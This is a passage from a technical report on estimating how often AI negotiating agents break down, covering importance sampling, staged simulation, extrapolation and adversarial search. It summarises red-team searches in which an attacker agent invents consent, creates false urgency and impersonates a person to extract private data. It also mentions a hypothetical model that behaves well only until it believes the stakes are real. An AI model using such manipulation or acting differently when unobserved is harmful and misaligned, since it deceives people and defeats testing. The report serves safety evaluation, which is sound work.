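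Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, report that the cross-entropy method can become very unstable when failures occur in several separate regions. They start with many possible regions, discard those that prove unnecessary, and add a broad distribution to keep exploring unlikely cases. This makes the method more stable in their engineering examples, but doesn't guarantee finding every failure region.

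*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves that missing a failure region can cause an undetected systematic underestimate. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) shows that both the cross-entropy method and staged simulation can fail this way. It offers a guaranteed upper bound on the failure probability, but only under an assumption about the shape of the failure region, roughly that making a dangerous case more extreme never makes it safe. That assumption would be hard to justify for agents that negotiate in ordinary language.

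### Evidence from language models

Researchers have applied importance sampling to single language models in two ways. Some change the questions, as in the example with type H. Others keep the question fixed and draw answers from an altered model that is more likely to fail, then reweight those answers to estimate the original model's failure rate.

Kim and colleagues varied the names and numbers in nine templates for school maths problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. They tested three small models and counted a failure when the majority of several attempts at a problem gave the wrong answer. Failures were often highly concentrated. On one template, for example, 82% of the failures of the open model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7.

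The best result was a 156-fold reduction in the number of runs needed for a given precision, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template. The next-best combination of model and template reached 17-fold, and some showed no gain. The 156-fold gain depended on taking the majority of 16 attempts, which removes most random errors and leaves the systematic ones. With four attempts, the gain for the same model and template was between 1.1-fold and 1.3-fold, and no combination exceeded 6.4-fold. A bargaining episode is a single attempt, so the smaller gains may be a better guide for bargaining.

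The lowest failure rate that Kim and colleagues estimated was about 1.7 in 10,000, well above the 1 in 100,000 in their title. They also left out combinations with no failures in the initial 100,000 cases. Their experiments therefore show that the method can measure failures more efficiently once ordinary sampling has found some. They don't show that it can find failures that ordinary sampling would miss.

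Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered the model instead. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests and estimated the chance of a harmful answer to each. They used a version of the cross-entropy method to choose an altered model that produced harmful answers more often but otherwise stayed close to the original. For most requests, 1,000 reweighted answers from the altered model gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary answers from the original. Across all experiments, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples, including for probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

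The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 ordinary answers contain one harmful answer on average. A single harmful answer is compatible with rates from 0.03 to 5.6 in 10,000, so agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence. Angell and colleagues also excluded requests with no harmful ordinary answers, since there was nothing to compare.

Some of the estimates are too low to check. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion, but for a reworded version it was 1.5 in 1,000. Small changes in wording may really matter this much, and ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers more readily. But the estimate of 5 in a trillion could also be so low because the altered model rarely gave the kinds of harmful answer that the original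 was most likely to give.

Yang and colleagues solved the checking problem by choosing simpler events. They studied 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. Most events were the appearance of a particular word in a text of 10 to 50 tokens (the words or parts of words that a model produces one at a time). Researchers can calculate the true rate of such an event accurately from the model's token probabilities, even when the rate is 1 in a billion.

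They trained an altered model for each event, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 million, 128 samples from the trained model were typically enough to get within a factor of 15 of the true rate 95% of the time. For events between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training. The main cross-entropy methods they tried were no better than ordinary sampling on texts of 50 tokens.

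The gains were smaller for events that could happen in more ways. The best gain, counting training, was 35-fold when three words had to appear in a given order and 11-fold when they could appear in any order. For an event that happened about 3 times in 1,000, training the altered model took far more computation than it saved.

Their method also needs a signal that shows, before any failure has occurred, which changes make one more likely. When the failure is the appearance of a word, the model's probability for that word is an almost perfect signal. A bargaining breakdown has no obvious equivalent, because it may emerge only after many messages. Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary step towards the failure, which in bargaining might be an ultimatum. But this would miss breakdowns that happen without an ultimatum.

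### What changes with two agents

When two agents negotiate, the weight of a transcript depends on everything that either of them writes. If the developer alters both agents A and B, the weight is

$$W = \prod_t \frac{f_A(a_t \mid \text{transcript so far})}{g_A(a_t \mid \text{transcript so far})} \times \prod_t \frac{f_B(b_t \mid \text{transcript so far})}{g_B(b_t \mid \text{transcript so far})},$$

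where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the tokens that A and B write. Angell and colleagues give a similar formula for a model talking to a simulated user, but haven't tested it.

Small differences in token probabilities multiply over a long transcript. Suppose the original and altered probabilities of each token typically differ by 5%, in either direction and independently. After 50 tokens, the effective sample size is about 88% of the number of transcripts. After 1,000 tokens it is about 8%, and after 10,000 it is less than one 70-billionth of the number of transcripts. The developer can limit this loss by altering the probabilities in only part of the transcript, such as the opening offer, because tokens with unaltered probabilities don't affect the weight.

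Altering only one agent has the same advantage, but may not make breakdowns common enough. In the earlier example, two agents each independently claim 60 out of 100 in 1% of episodes, and negotiations break down only if both do. Altering one agent to claim 60 half the time raises breakdowns from 1 in 10,000 episodes to 1 in 200 and cuts the variance about 50-fold. Altering both agents this way raises breakdowns to 1 in 4 and cuts the original variance about 3,300-fold.

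That calculation assumes that B doesn't respond to A. In a real negotiation, a more aggressive A might make B concede, which would make breakdowns rarer instead of more common. Or the altered A might cause breakdowns through threats that the original would almost never make. Those breakdowns would have tiny weights and add almost nothing to the estimate, while the breakdowns that occur in ordinary use, such as polite stalemates, might hardly appear in the test. The weights correct for B's changed behaviour on average, but with a limited number of episodes the developer could easily miss these ordinary breakdowns, as with type K.

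Many of the most capable models are also closed, so outside developers cannot alter them directly or see all the token probabilities needed to calculate the weights. A company could do both for its own agent, but usually not for another company's. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid altering the model by focusing on unfinished answers that seem likely to lead to a failure, but their method still uses the model's internal activity to identify those answers.

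Reweighting the scenarios avoids multiplying probability ratios over a conversation. It also doesn't require the agents' output probabilities, so it can be used with closed models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which gave Kim and colleagues their best result. The developer leaves the agents unchanged and draws more scenarios with, for example, narrow bargaining zones or short deadlines. Each scenario's weight depends only on how often it comes up in ordinary use and in the test, so it is fixed before the first message. The work on self-driving cars is a precedent with several interacting parties, though in traffic rather than negotiation.

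Reweighting scenarios helps only if breakdowns are concentrated in some of them. If every scenario breaks down once in 10,000 episodes because of an unlucky choice of words, no mix of scenarios will make breakdowns more common.

The developer also needs to know how often each scenario occurs in ordinary use. If type H makes up 0.2% of real negotiations instead of the assumed 0.1%, the estimate will be half the true rate. Once better figures are available, the developer can correct this error by recalculating the weights, without running new episodes. The developer can also recalculate them when the agents move to a market with a different mix of scenarios, provided the test included enough of the scenarios that matter there.

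No published study appears to have used importance sampling to estimate how often bargaining between AI agents breaks down. The closest work, *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026), checks whether language models produce a plausible range of outcomes when they simulate negotiations among several parties. It notes that documented human negotiations of this kind never all end the same way, so a simulation in which they do is suspect. Importance sampling can't correct for an unrealistic simulation, because the weights only turn the test results into an estimate of the breakdown rate that the same simulation would have under its ordinary distribution.

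## Estimating rare breakdowns through intermediate stages and extrapolation

Staged simulation estimates the probability of a rare breakdown by multiplying the probabilities of the less rare steps that lead to it. To estimate these, the developer saves encounters that have started to go wrong and continues each of them many times. Unlike importance sampling, which makes breakdowns more common by changing the scenarios or the agents, staged simulation leaves both unchanged. Depending on the version, it is also called splitting or subset simulation. *SCARCE* (2026) describes subset simulation as a long-established way to estimate how rarely engineered structures fail.

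### Four steps of one in ten

The developer first chooses a severity score, which ranks transcripts by how close they seem to a breakdown, and then a series of levels on that score. In a negotiation, the levels could be a rejected offer, an ultimatum, a threat and a hostile act such as sabotage. Let $L_k$ mean that an episode reaches level $k$ or a higher one. The chance of a hostile act is then

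$$p = P(L_1)\times P(L_2\mid L_1)\times P(L_3\mid L_2)\times P(L_4\mid L_3).$$

With 200 runs per level, the test could go like this:

1. Run 200 negotiations from the start, and save each one when an offer is rejected. Suppose this happens in 20 of them.
2. Continue each of the 20 saved negotiations ten times, with new random choices each time. Suppose 20 of these 200 runs reach an ultimatum, and save them at that point.
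3. Continue from the ultimatums in the same way. Suppose 20 runs reach a threat.
4. Continue from the threats. Suppose 20 runs end in a hostile act.
5. Multiply the four fractions, which gives $0.1^4$, or 1 in 10,000.

If all the runs at each level were independent, the relative error of the estimate would be about

$$\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{4}\frac{1-p_k}{200\,p_k}} = \sqrt{4\times\frac{0.9}{20}} \approx 42\%,$$

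where $p_k$ is the chance of reaching level $k$ from the level below. An ordinary test of 800 episodes would produce 0.08 hostile acts on average, and would need to be about 56,000 episodes long to be as precise. The advantage grows as breakdowns become rarer. Two more levels of 10% would bring the estimate down to one in a million with 1,200 runs and an ideal error of 52%, while ordinary sampling would need 3.7 million episodes.

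The real error will be larger, because the ten continuations of each negotiation share a history. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, each set of 200 continuations is equivalent to about 36 independent runs, and the error rises to about 89%. All the hostile acts might come from one or two of the original negotiations. A sensible check is to repeat the whole procedure several times from scratch and compare the estimates.

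### Saving and restarting a negotiation

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) uses staged simulation to study network failures. Whenever a run reaches a new level, it stores everything the simulator needs to restart from that point. For AI agents, that includes the messages, each agent's private notes, the time left, and the state of any files or accounts the agents have used. If one agent has deleted the other's files, restoring the messages alone isn't enough. The method only works in simulation, because the developer can't return a real counterpart or a live market to an earlier state.

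The agents must also behave partly at random. If the developer switches off random word choice and nothing else in the simulation varies, all ten continuations will be identical.

Unlike altering the agents, restarting avoids importance weights, which become very unequal over a long conversation, and doesn't require access to a model's output probabilities. But it may not be exact for closed models if the provider hides part of the model's reasoning.

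Liu and colleagues tested a closely related method, weighted ensemble, on single language models. It keeps a fixed number of unfinished texts and sorts them into groups at regular checkpoints. It then copies texts in rare groups and drops some in crowded ones, so that each group gets about the same number of continuations. Each text has a weight, and copying and dropping leave each group's total weight unchanged, so the estimate is correct on average however the texts are grouped.

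Weighted ensemble also lets a developer change the definition of failure after sampling. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story after generating the texts, which made toxic stories almost seven times as common. The best versions of weighted ensemble still came within about 2% of the reference rate, while two methods that had steered the model towards stories meeting the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low. A developer could likewise decide later to count threats as breakdowns.

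### Sudden jumps and misleading scores

Staged simulation can miss breakdowns when agents jump straight to the worst act. Suppose gradual escalation leads to a hostile act in 1 in 10,000 negotiations, and in another 1 in 10,000 an agent attacks in its first message. The true rate is 2 in 10,000. The first 200 runs have a 98% chance of including no first-message attack, and later runs can't produce one because their first messages are already fixed. In that case the estimate will be about 1 in 10,000, half the true rate. If the first 200 runs do include a first-message attack, the estimate will be about 51 in 10,000. The sudden escalations in the 2024 wargame suggest that language models can jump straight to hostile acts.

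A score that ranks transcripts badly causes a similar problem. If it measures hostile language but most breakdowns are polite stalemates, the developer will continue the heated negotiations and discard the calm ones, where most breakdowns would have occurred. Weighted ensemble avoids this bias because it keeps some transcripts from every group, but a bad score still makes its estimates imprecise.

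Liu and colleagues measured how much the score matters, using a small story-writing model and an opening that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. When they grouped unfinished stories by how toxic they were so far, the method was 0.38 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Random groups were worse, at 0.18 times. The best version grouped stories by the model's internal activity at first and by toxicity later, and was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. The start of a story may contain nothing toxic even if the story is heading that way, and the opening messages in a negotiation probably can also show no sign of a coming breakdown.

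The ideal score is the probability that an unfinished transcript will end in breakdown. Yang and colleagues point out that before the first message, this is the breakdown probability itself, so calculating the score means solving the original problem. Training a model to predict the score is also difficult, because 10,000 ordinary episodes would contain only one example of a 1-in-10,000 breakdown on average. Yang and colleagues tried an existing method that makes small changes to a text and uses a score to guide the search, but it never produced the target event when the true probability was below about 1 in 100,000.

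Developers therefore need a good substitute for the ideal score. In a price negotiation, the number of rounds left and the gap between the latest offers might predict an impasse better than the agents' tone. A developer could test this by continuing a sample of transcripts with high and low scores and checking which group reaches the next level more often.

### RareTrap

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply subset simulation to prompts instead of unfinished conversations. Their system, RareTrap, only needs to send prompts to a model and read its responses. It draws 200 random numbers and uses the vocabulary of a second model, the surrogate, to turn them into a 40-token prompt. After 1,000 prompts, it keeps the 100 with the most severe responses. It then makes small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts and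 accepts a change only if the new response still meets a severity threshold. Once it has 1,000 prompts again, it raises the threshold and repeats.

Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models for two kinds of excessive output: responses of at least 20,000 tokens and responses that consist almost entirely of repetition. They also tested two frontier models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for excessive length. None of the tests involved conflict between agents.

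They report that RareTrap can estimate these probabilities with as few as 200 evaluations, each consisting of one prompt and its response. That number was enough only when at least 10% of prompts caused the behaviour, which made staging unnecessary. This was the case in 16 of the 40 tests of open-weight models, and the others took between 1,900 and 3,700 evaluations. For GPT-5.4, RareTrap used 1,900 evaluations to estimate a probability of 1.3%, but an ordinary test of that size would have produced about 25 overlong responses. Staging was more useful for Claude Sonnet 4.6. At medium reasoning effort, RareTrap used 3,700 evaluations to estimate that 2.3 in 10,000 responses would exceed 6,000 tokens. An ordinary test of that size would have produced fewer than one such response on average.

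The results also show that a sudden jump in severity isn't always a problem. When the model OLMo-3-7B served as its own surrogate, the thresholds rose from 479 tokens to 992 and then straight to 20,000. Responses that failed to stop usually ran on until they hit the limit. RareTrap could still find them because prompts that led to fairly long responses were much more likely to lead to endless ones. About 39% of the prompts at the 992-token level did, compared with 0.4% of all prompts. Staged simulation of negotiations could handle jumps in the same way if sudden attacks arise in the same scenarios that cause mild disputes.

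Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities are "controlled reference measures" and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The prompts are strings of tokens that few users would write, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The estimates also depend heavily on the choice of surrogate. The estimated chance that Qwen3.8-27B would repeat itself was 5% with one surrogate and 0.09% with another.

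The estimates seem accurate for the prompts that RareTrap generates. In all four comparisons with ordinary sampling, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% confidence interval. Eshra and colleagues make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities, and they note that tied scores can bias the results. Ties would be common in bargaining if the score had only a few levels, such as "ultimatum" and "threat".

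A bargaining version could vary the stakes, outside options and deadline instead of the words of a prompt. If the developer sampled these at the frequencies found in ordinary use, the result would estimate the breakdown rate in that use.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest scenarios

Staged simulation has to reach actual breakdowns, whereas extrapolation tries to predict failures too rare to appear in the test. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest questions in a small test to the riskiest question in a much larger set.

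If question $i$ has probability $q_i$ of producing an unwanted answer, they convert it to a score $\psi_i = -\ln(-\ln q_i)$, which rises with the risk. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern:

$$\ln P(\psi_i > \psi) \approx a\psi + b .$$

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. They then find the score that only one question in $n$ should exceed and convert it back to a probability:

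$$Q(n) = \exp\!\left(-e^{(\ln n + b)/a}\right).$$

Because $a$ is negative, the forecast rises with $n$. Each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies the logarithm of the risk by the same factor. Suppose a developer finds that one bargaining scenario in 100 has a breakdown probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. The magnitude of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it will shrink to 2.67 for one scenario in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 scenarios would then break down about once in 60 episodes.

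Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000, up to 900 times as many. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, forecast too low 72% of the time. But the better method's average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of its forecasts must have been very far off. Each line is fitted to only ten points, so a few unusual requests can change the forecast considerably.

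To work for bargaining, the method would need accurate breakdown probabilities for at least the ten riskiest scenarios in the test. Jones and colleagues could usually calculate the probability of a particular answer from the model's token probabilities. Negotiations can break down in far too many ways to calculate the probability of breakdown like this, so a developer would have to run each scenario repeatedly. Measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 to within about a third takes 100,000 ordinary episodes per scenario, or 100 million for a test of 1,000 scenarios. Staged simulation with 800 runs per scenario would reduce the total to 800,000, if a good severity score were available.

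The test scenarios would also have to come from the same distribution as those in deployment. Jones and colleagues assume this for their questions, but it is harder to ensure for negotiations, because the counterparts may change too.

The riskiest scenarios in the test must also resemble the even riskier ones that the test missed. Extrapolation could work well if breakdowns become steadily more likely as the bargaining zone narrows. But if one scenario in 100,000 contains a contract term that always causes a breakdown, a test of 1,000 scenarios will probably miss it, and the ten highest scores will not reflect it. The ten highest-scoring scenarios should also be unrelated, not variants of one template.

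### Estimating risk from a model's internals

Some failures may be so hard to trigger that no test will find them. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes the year is 2032. Testers could give it fake news articles from 2032, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies and realise it was being tested. An agent that bargains fairly until it is convinced the stakes are real would pose the same problem.

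Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center, which wants to estimate such risks by analysing the model's internal calculations instead of searching for a bad input. The center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once. If each is active 1% of the time and they are independent, the chance of catastrophe is $0.01^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$. Nobody could find such a case by sampling, but someone who understood the model's structure could calculate its probability. But the result depends heavily on assuming independence, as it does with two agents that both make high demands.

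In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested this approach on small language models with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often a model would choose a particular next token when the true probability was between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each method was limited to about the computation needed to run the model 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would usually not have produced the token even once.

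The main internal method splits the model's final activations for each input into two parts and treats the parts as independent. It combines every first part with every second part, so 65,000 real samples would give about four billion artificial ones. The method worked better than ordinary sampling but worse than two importance-sampling methods that searched for inputs likely to produce the target token.

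That comparison may make importance sampling look better than it is. Wu and Hilton adjusted all the estimates using the true probabilities, partly because their measure of error becomes infinite when an estimate is zero. A developer wouldn't know the true probabilities, so they couldn't make this adjustment. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduces a measure that can handle estimates of zero without the adjustment. It also applies staged simulation to the internal activity of small models, raising the threshold until the target token scores highest.

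When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method beat the strongest alternative on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, Wu and Hilton's internal method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's method also has a bias that more runs can't remove, because it samples from a simplified statistical model of the network's activity.

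The Alignment Research Center has since turned to simpler networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a way to estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running the network. On networks with four hidden layers, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of ordinary sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It can also estimate the probabilities of rare events. With about as much computation as $N$ samples would take, its relative error was sometimes below 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than $1/N$.

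So far, this method works only for untrained networks with random weights. Training creates structure that the method would have to find and take into account, which is difficult even in tiny networks. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters, and the center would consider it a major breakthrough to match ordinary sampling on most of the larger models in it.

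Negotiating agents are much larger, and their behaviour develops over many messages. Hilton accepts that a practical method would have to handle long sequences of random choices and the use of outside tools, and calls this "scarily ambitious". Applying such a method to bargaining would also require access to the internals of both agents.

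## Adversarial search for breakdown scenarios

Importance sampling and staged simulation make breakdowns more common in a test, but they keep track of how often each case would ordinarily occur. Adversarial search doesn't. It changes the scenario, its wording or the counterpart's strategy in whatever way makes a breakdown more likely, and so looks for

$$\max_{s\in V}\; q_s ,$$

where $q_s$ is the chance that scenario $s$ ends in breakdown and $V$ is the set of scenarios in which some agreement would benefit every party. The frequency of each scenario, $w_s$, doesn't appear, although the overall breakdown rate depends on it. Eshra and colleagues note that automated searches of this kind reveal where and how a model fails, but not how probable the failure is.

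### One search, step by step

A developer wants to know what could stop two agents from agreeing on a price for the used machine. The search can change the deadline, the outside options and what each agent knows about the other's limit. A language model acts as the optimiser, which reads the transcripts and proposes the next scenario. The search might go like this:

1. The buyer will pay up to 100, the seller will accept 80, each knows the other's limit, and they have six rounds. They agree in all five runs, usually in the third round.
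2. The optimiser cuts the deadline to two rounds and hides the limits. One run in five breaks down.
3. It gives the buyer another dealer who charges 84, which narrows the bargaining zone to 80–84. Four runs in five break down.
4. It lowers the dealer's price to 78. All five runs end without a deal, but no price now suits both sides, so these are correct no-deals and the developer discards the scenario.
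5. The developer returns to the scenario from step 3 and runs it 20 more times. It breaks down 11 times.

Without the check in step 4, the search would tend towards impossible deals, because they are the easiest way to raise the score. The developer can make this check because the simulator contains both limits, as in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. The deal must also be possible in the time allowed, because a failure is not evidence about the agents if the deadline passes before the seller can answer an offer.

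The extra runs in step 5 correct for luck. If 100 candidate scenarios all broke down 20% of the time and the developer ran each five times, there would be a 49% chance that at least one would break down four or more times. The search would then pick that scenario as the worst, although it was no worse than the others.

### From robots and aircraft to language models

When failures are rare, a search has few examples to learn from. For a simulated humanoid robot and car, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) trained a failure predictor on weaker versions of the same agent, which failed more often. The search then tested the agent from the starting conditions that the predictor rated most dangerous. It took about 33 episodes to find a failure of the humanoid, compared with about 110,000 for random testing.

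Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, looked for failures that were likely to happen. They tested a prototype system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft. Their search controlled the chance events in the simulation, such as the pilots' manoeuvres, and earned a higher score for bringing the aircraft closer together and for choosing more probable events. If a search isn't rewarded for choosing probable events, it can almost always produce a failure, for example by making an oncoming car swerve at the last moment and cause a crash that no driver could avoid. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars.

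The aircraft researchers also searched for encounters in which the new system failed and its predecessor didn't. A developer could look for negotiations in which a new agent fails to reach a deal but an older one succeeds. This would help separate an agent's mistakes from the breakdowns that self-interested agents with private limits can't avoid.

In games, an adversarial search can consist of training an opponent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained one against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, but it loses to human amateurs because it learned to provoke one particular blunder rather than to play well. An earlier search had found a different trick, which made KataGo end the game too soon. The researchers blocked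 that trick, repeated the search and found the blunder.

*Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (Zhang and Yang, 2025) applied automated search to conversations between language-model agents. One agent held private information about a person, and another tried to obtain it. The search rewrote the second agent's instructions in 30 parallel threads over ten steps. Each step tested every new version once and the most promising one ten more times, for a total of 400 simulations in each of five scenarios.

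Zhang and Yang scored leakage from 0%, if nothing leaked, to 100%, if everything leaked in the first action. The average score rose from 3.4% to 76.0% as the search found that the attacker could invent consent and create false urgency. A new rule requiring the first agent to verify consent reduced the score to 2.5%. A second search raised it to 42.2% by having the attacker impersonate the person concerned. Zhang and Yang ran each scenario 20 more times after each search to avoid reporting lucky results.

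Another approach, fuzzing, makes random changes to a program's inputs and builds on those that trigger new behaviour. In *FLARE*, Hui, Li and colleagues (2026) used fuzzing to test 16 open-source multi-agent applications. They found 61 failures specific to multi-agent systems, such as agents stuck in endless loops, and five crashes. The tools they used for comparison found between two and six crashes and none of the other failures. Traditional tools can't detect whether a conversation has gone wrong. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a search for failures in single models that is split between known weak areas and less explored ones.

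None of these searches targeted bargaining breakdowns, but Zhang and Yang's design would need little change to find them. The developer would replace the leakage score with the breakdown rate and check that a good deal remained possible.

### Existence and frequency

One valid breakdown refutes the claim that two agents never break down, but it shows almost nothing about how often they do. In the aircraft study, 18 of 100 searches found a near-collision, which measures how often the search succeeds rather than how often aircraft come too close. A later version of the system had near-collisions at a rate of 1.7 in 10,000 across about six million simulated encounters run without a search.

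A discovered scenario gives a lower limit on the overall breakdown rate, $p \ge w_s q_s$, if the developer knows how often that scenario occurs. If the scenario makes up one negotiation in 50,000 ($w_s$) and breaks down 55% of the time ($q_s$), the overall rate is at least 1.1 in 100,000. If the developer has no idea how common the scenario is, the lower limit could be practically zero.

Whether search finds a breakdown faster than random testing depends on how the risk is distributed across scenarios. Suppose a scenario has three settings with 100 possible values each, which gives a million scenarios. All are equally common, and the developer can run 10,000 episodes. The table shows the chance of finding at least one breakdown for two kinds of failure, both with an overall rate of one in a million.

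| Failure | Random testing | Search with a helpful score | Search without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scenario always breaks down, the others never do | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Every scenario breaks down once in a million episodes | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If the score rises whenever one of the settings takes its dangerous value, the search can try the 100 values of each setting in turn and find the breakdown within 300 episodes. Without such a score, searching is no better than guessing, and with a misleading score it can be worse. If every scenario is equally risky, there is no worst one to find, but a search might still find a counterpart that makes them all riskier.

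Real failures can be concentrated or spread out. The maths failures that Kim and colleagues studied were often concentrated on a single value, but Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures on one template were spread fairly evenly across the values of every setting.

### When a search finds nothing

If 10,000 random episodes all end well, the upper bound on the breakdown rate is 3 in 10,000, whatever kind of failure the agents have. A search of the same size that finds nothing gives no such bound, because its scenarios aren't a random sample. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that in their 82 unsuccessful aircraft searches, a near-collision may have been impossible from those starting positions, or the search may have missed it.

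A failed search should reassure the developer more if the search was likely to find a breakdown scenario had one existed. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that such a scenario exists. If the search would find an existing scenario 80% of the time, a failed search lowers that chance to 17%. If it would find one only 10% of the time, the chance is still 47% after a failed search.

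Searchers can easily overestimate their chance of finding failures. Zhang and Yang found no successful attacks on GPT-4.1 in the first steps of their search, but significant weaknesses by the end. If they had stopped early, the model would have looked safe. The search also worked less well with a weaker model as the optimiser.

Coverage figures are also inconclusive. Hui and colleagues report that their tests covered 96.9% of the possible interactions between agents, but a language model listed those interactions from each application's source code, so the total omits any behaviour the model failed to anticipate. The percentage also doesn't reflect how often each interaction would occur in use.

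A developer needs a strong assumption about what the search would have found to turn a failed search into a bound on the breakdown rate. Suppose the search would find, with 95% probability, any group of similar breakdown scenarios that makes up at least 1 in 100,000 of ordinary use. A failed search is then good evidence against any one group of that size. But 1,000 smaller groups, each making up 1 in 1,000,000 of ordinary use, could still produce an overall breakdown rate of 1 in 1,000.

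A developer can test the assumption by planting breakdowns, for example by telling an agent to refuse any price that ends in 7. As with bugs in a parser, real breakdowns may be harder to find than planted ones.

### Whether a discovered case could happen

Some near-collisions in the aircraft study depended on pilots steering against the system's instruction for a few seconds before obeying it, which pilots don't normally do. A search for bargaining failures could similarly combine a two-round deadline, a tiny bargaining zone and a confusing contract, although no real market has all three. A failure under those conditions would still refute a claim about all possible scenarios, but not a claim about ordinary use.

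Limiting the search to realistic scenarios can make it less effective at finding failures. *SPHINX* (2026) notes that methods that generate traffic from real data often produce realistic situations but don't necessarily target the weaknesses of the model being tested. A compromise is to score each scenario on both danger and likelihood, as the aircraft researchers did, but this requires a good estimate of the likelihood.

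The counterpart can be unrealistic too. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested buyers against sellers that begged, insulted the buyer or refused nearly every offer. GPT-5.4's average reward was 0.38 against the begging seller, 0.13 against the insulting one and about zero against the one that refused nearly every offer. A company that wants to sell its goods has little reason to deploy that last seller. Failing to reach a deal with it is also weak evidence of a flaw in the buyer, because it would rarely agree with anyone.

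People are more likely to use a strange strategy when they can profit from it. Human experts learned the strategy that Wang and colleagues discovered and used it to beat several superhuman Go programs. But a Go player wins when the opponent loses, whereas both sides lose when bargaining breaks down, so a counterpart usually has no reason to look for ways to cause a breakdown.

Counterparts are more likely to search for better deals than for breakdowns. *EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) evolved a buyer's displays of emotion over many simulated price negotiations, using 20 scenarios based on online classified adverts. The buyer's reward rose with its savings, fell with the number of rounds and was zero if there was no deal. This discourages breakdowns with the sellers used in the search, but a buyer that has learned how far it can push one seller may push another too far.

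Some counterparts would gain from a breakdown, such as a competitor that wants the other company's agent to lose a customer, or an extortionist who needs to make threats credible. Their searches would make dangerous scenarios more common. Suppose negotiations break down 90% of the time in a scenario that arises by chance in one negotiation in a million. If 1% of counterparts learn to create that scenario on purpose, breakdowns from it become 10,000 times as common.

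Zhang and Yang's impersonation attack, which was found in simulation, also succeeded in three of five attempts against a GPT-5.1 agent that used a real email account. This result is compatible with a success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%, but it establishes that the weakness also exists outside simulation.

### Turning discovered cases into a rate

To estimate how much a discovered breakdown adds to the overall rate, the developer first has to work out what caused it. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a system that collected 1,244 failures from 22 agent configurations and summarised them in 536 descriptions of failure types. The system then writes new tasks that keep the suspected cause but change the context, to test whether the same agent repeats the mistake.

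The new tasks have to be separate from those used in the search. In *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of organising an agent's work on 40 tasks. The best one led the standard method by 3.75 percentage points, but the lead disappeared when they retested on 40 other tasks. They also searched for the kinds of task that most weakened the lead, but the results varied too much across resamples of the tasks to be worth reusing.

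Suppose the search suggests that breakdowns happen when the agents have two rounds and a bargaining zone narrower than 5. The developer writes 200 new scenarios of this type, runs each once and sees 60 breakdowns, a rate of 30%. If one negotiation in 5,000 is of this type, the type contributes about 6 breakdowns per 100,000 negotiations. The developer still needs a random sample to estimate the breakdown rate in all other negotiations. The developer can also use this type to design a proposal distribution for importance sampling. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* used its failure predictor this way and obtained unbiased estimates of the overall failure rate.

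### Estimating the types nobody has seen

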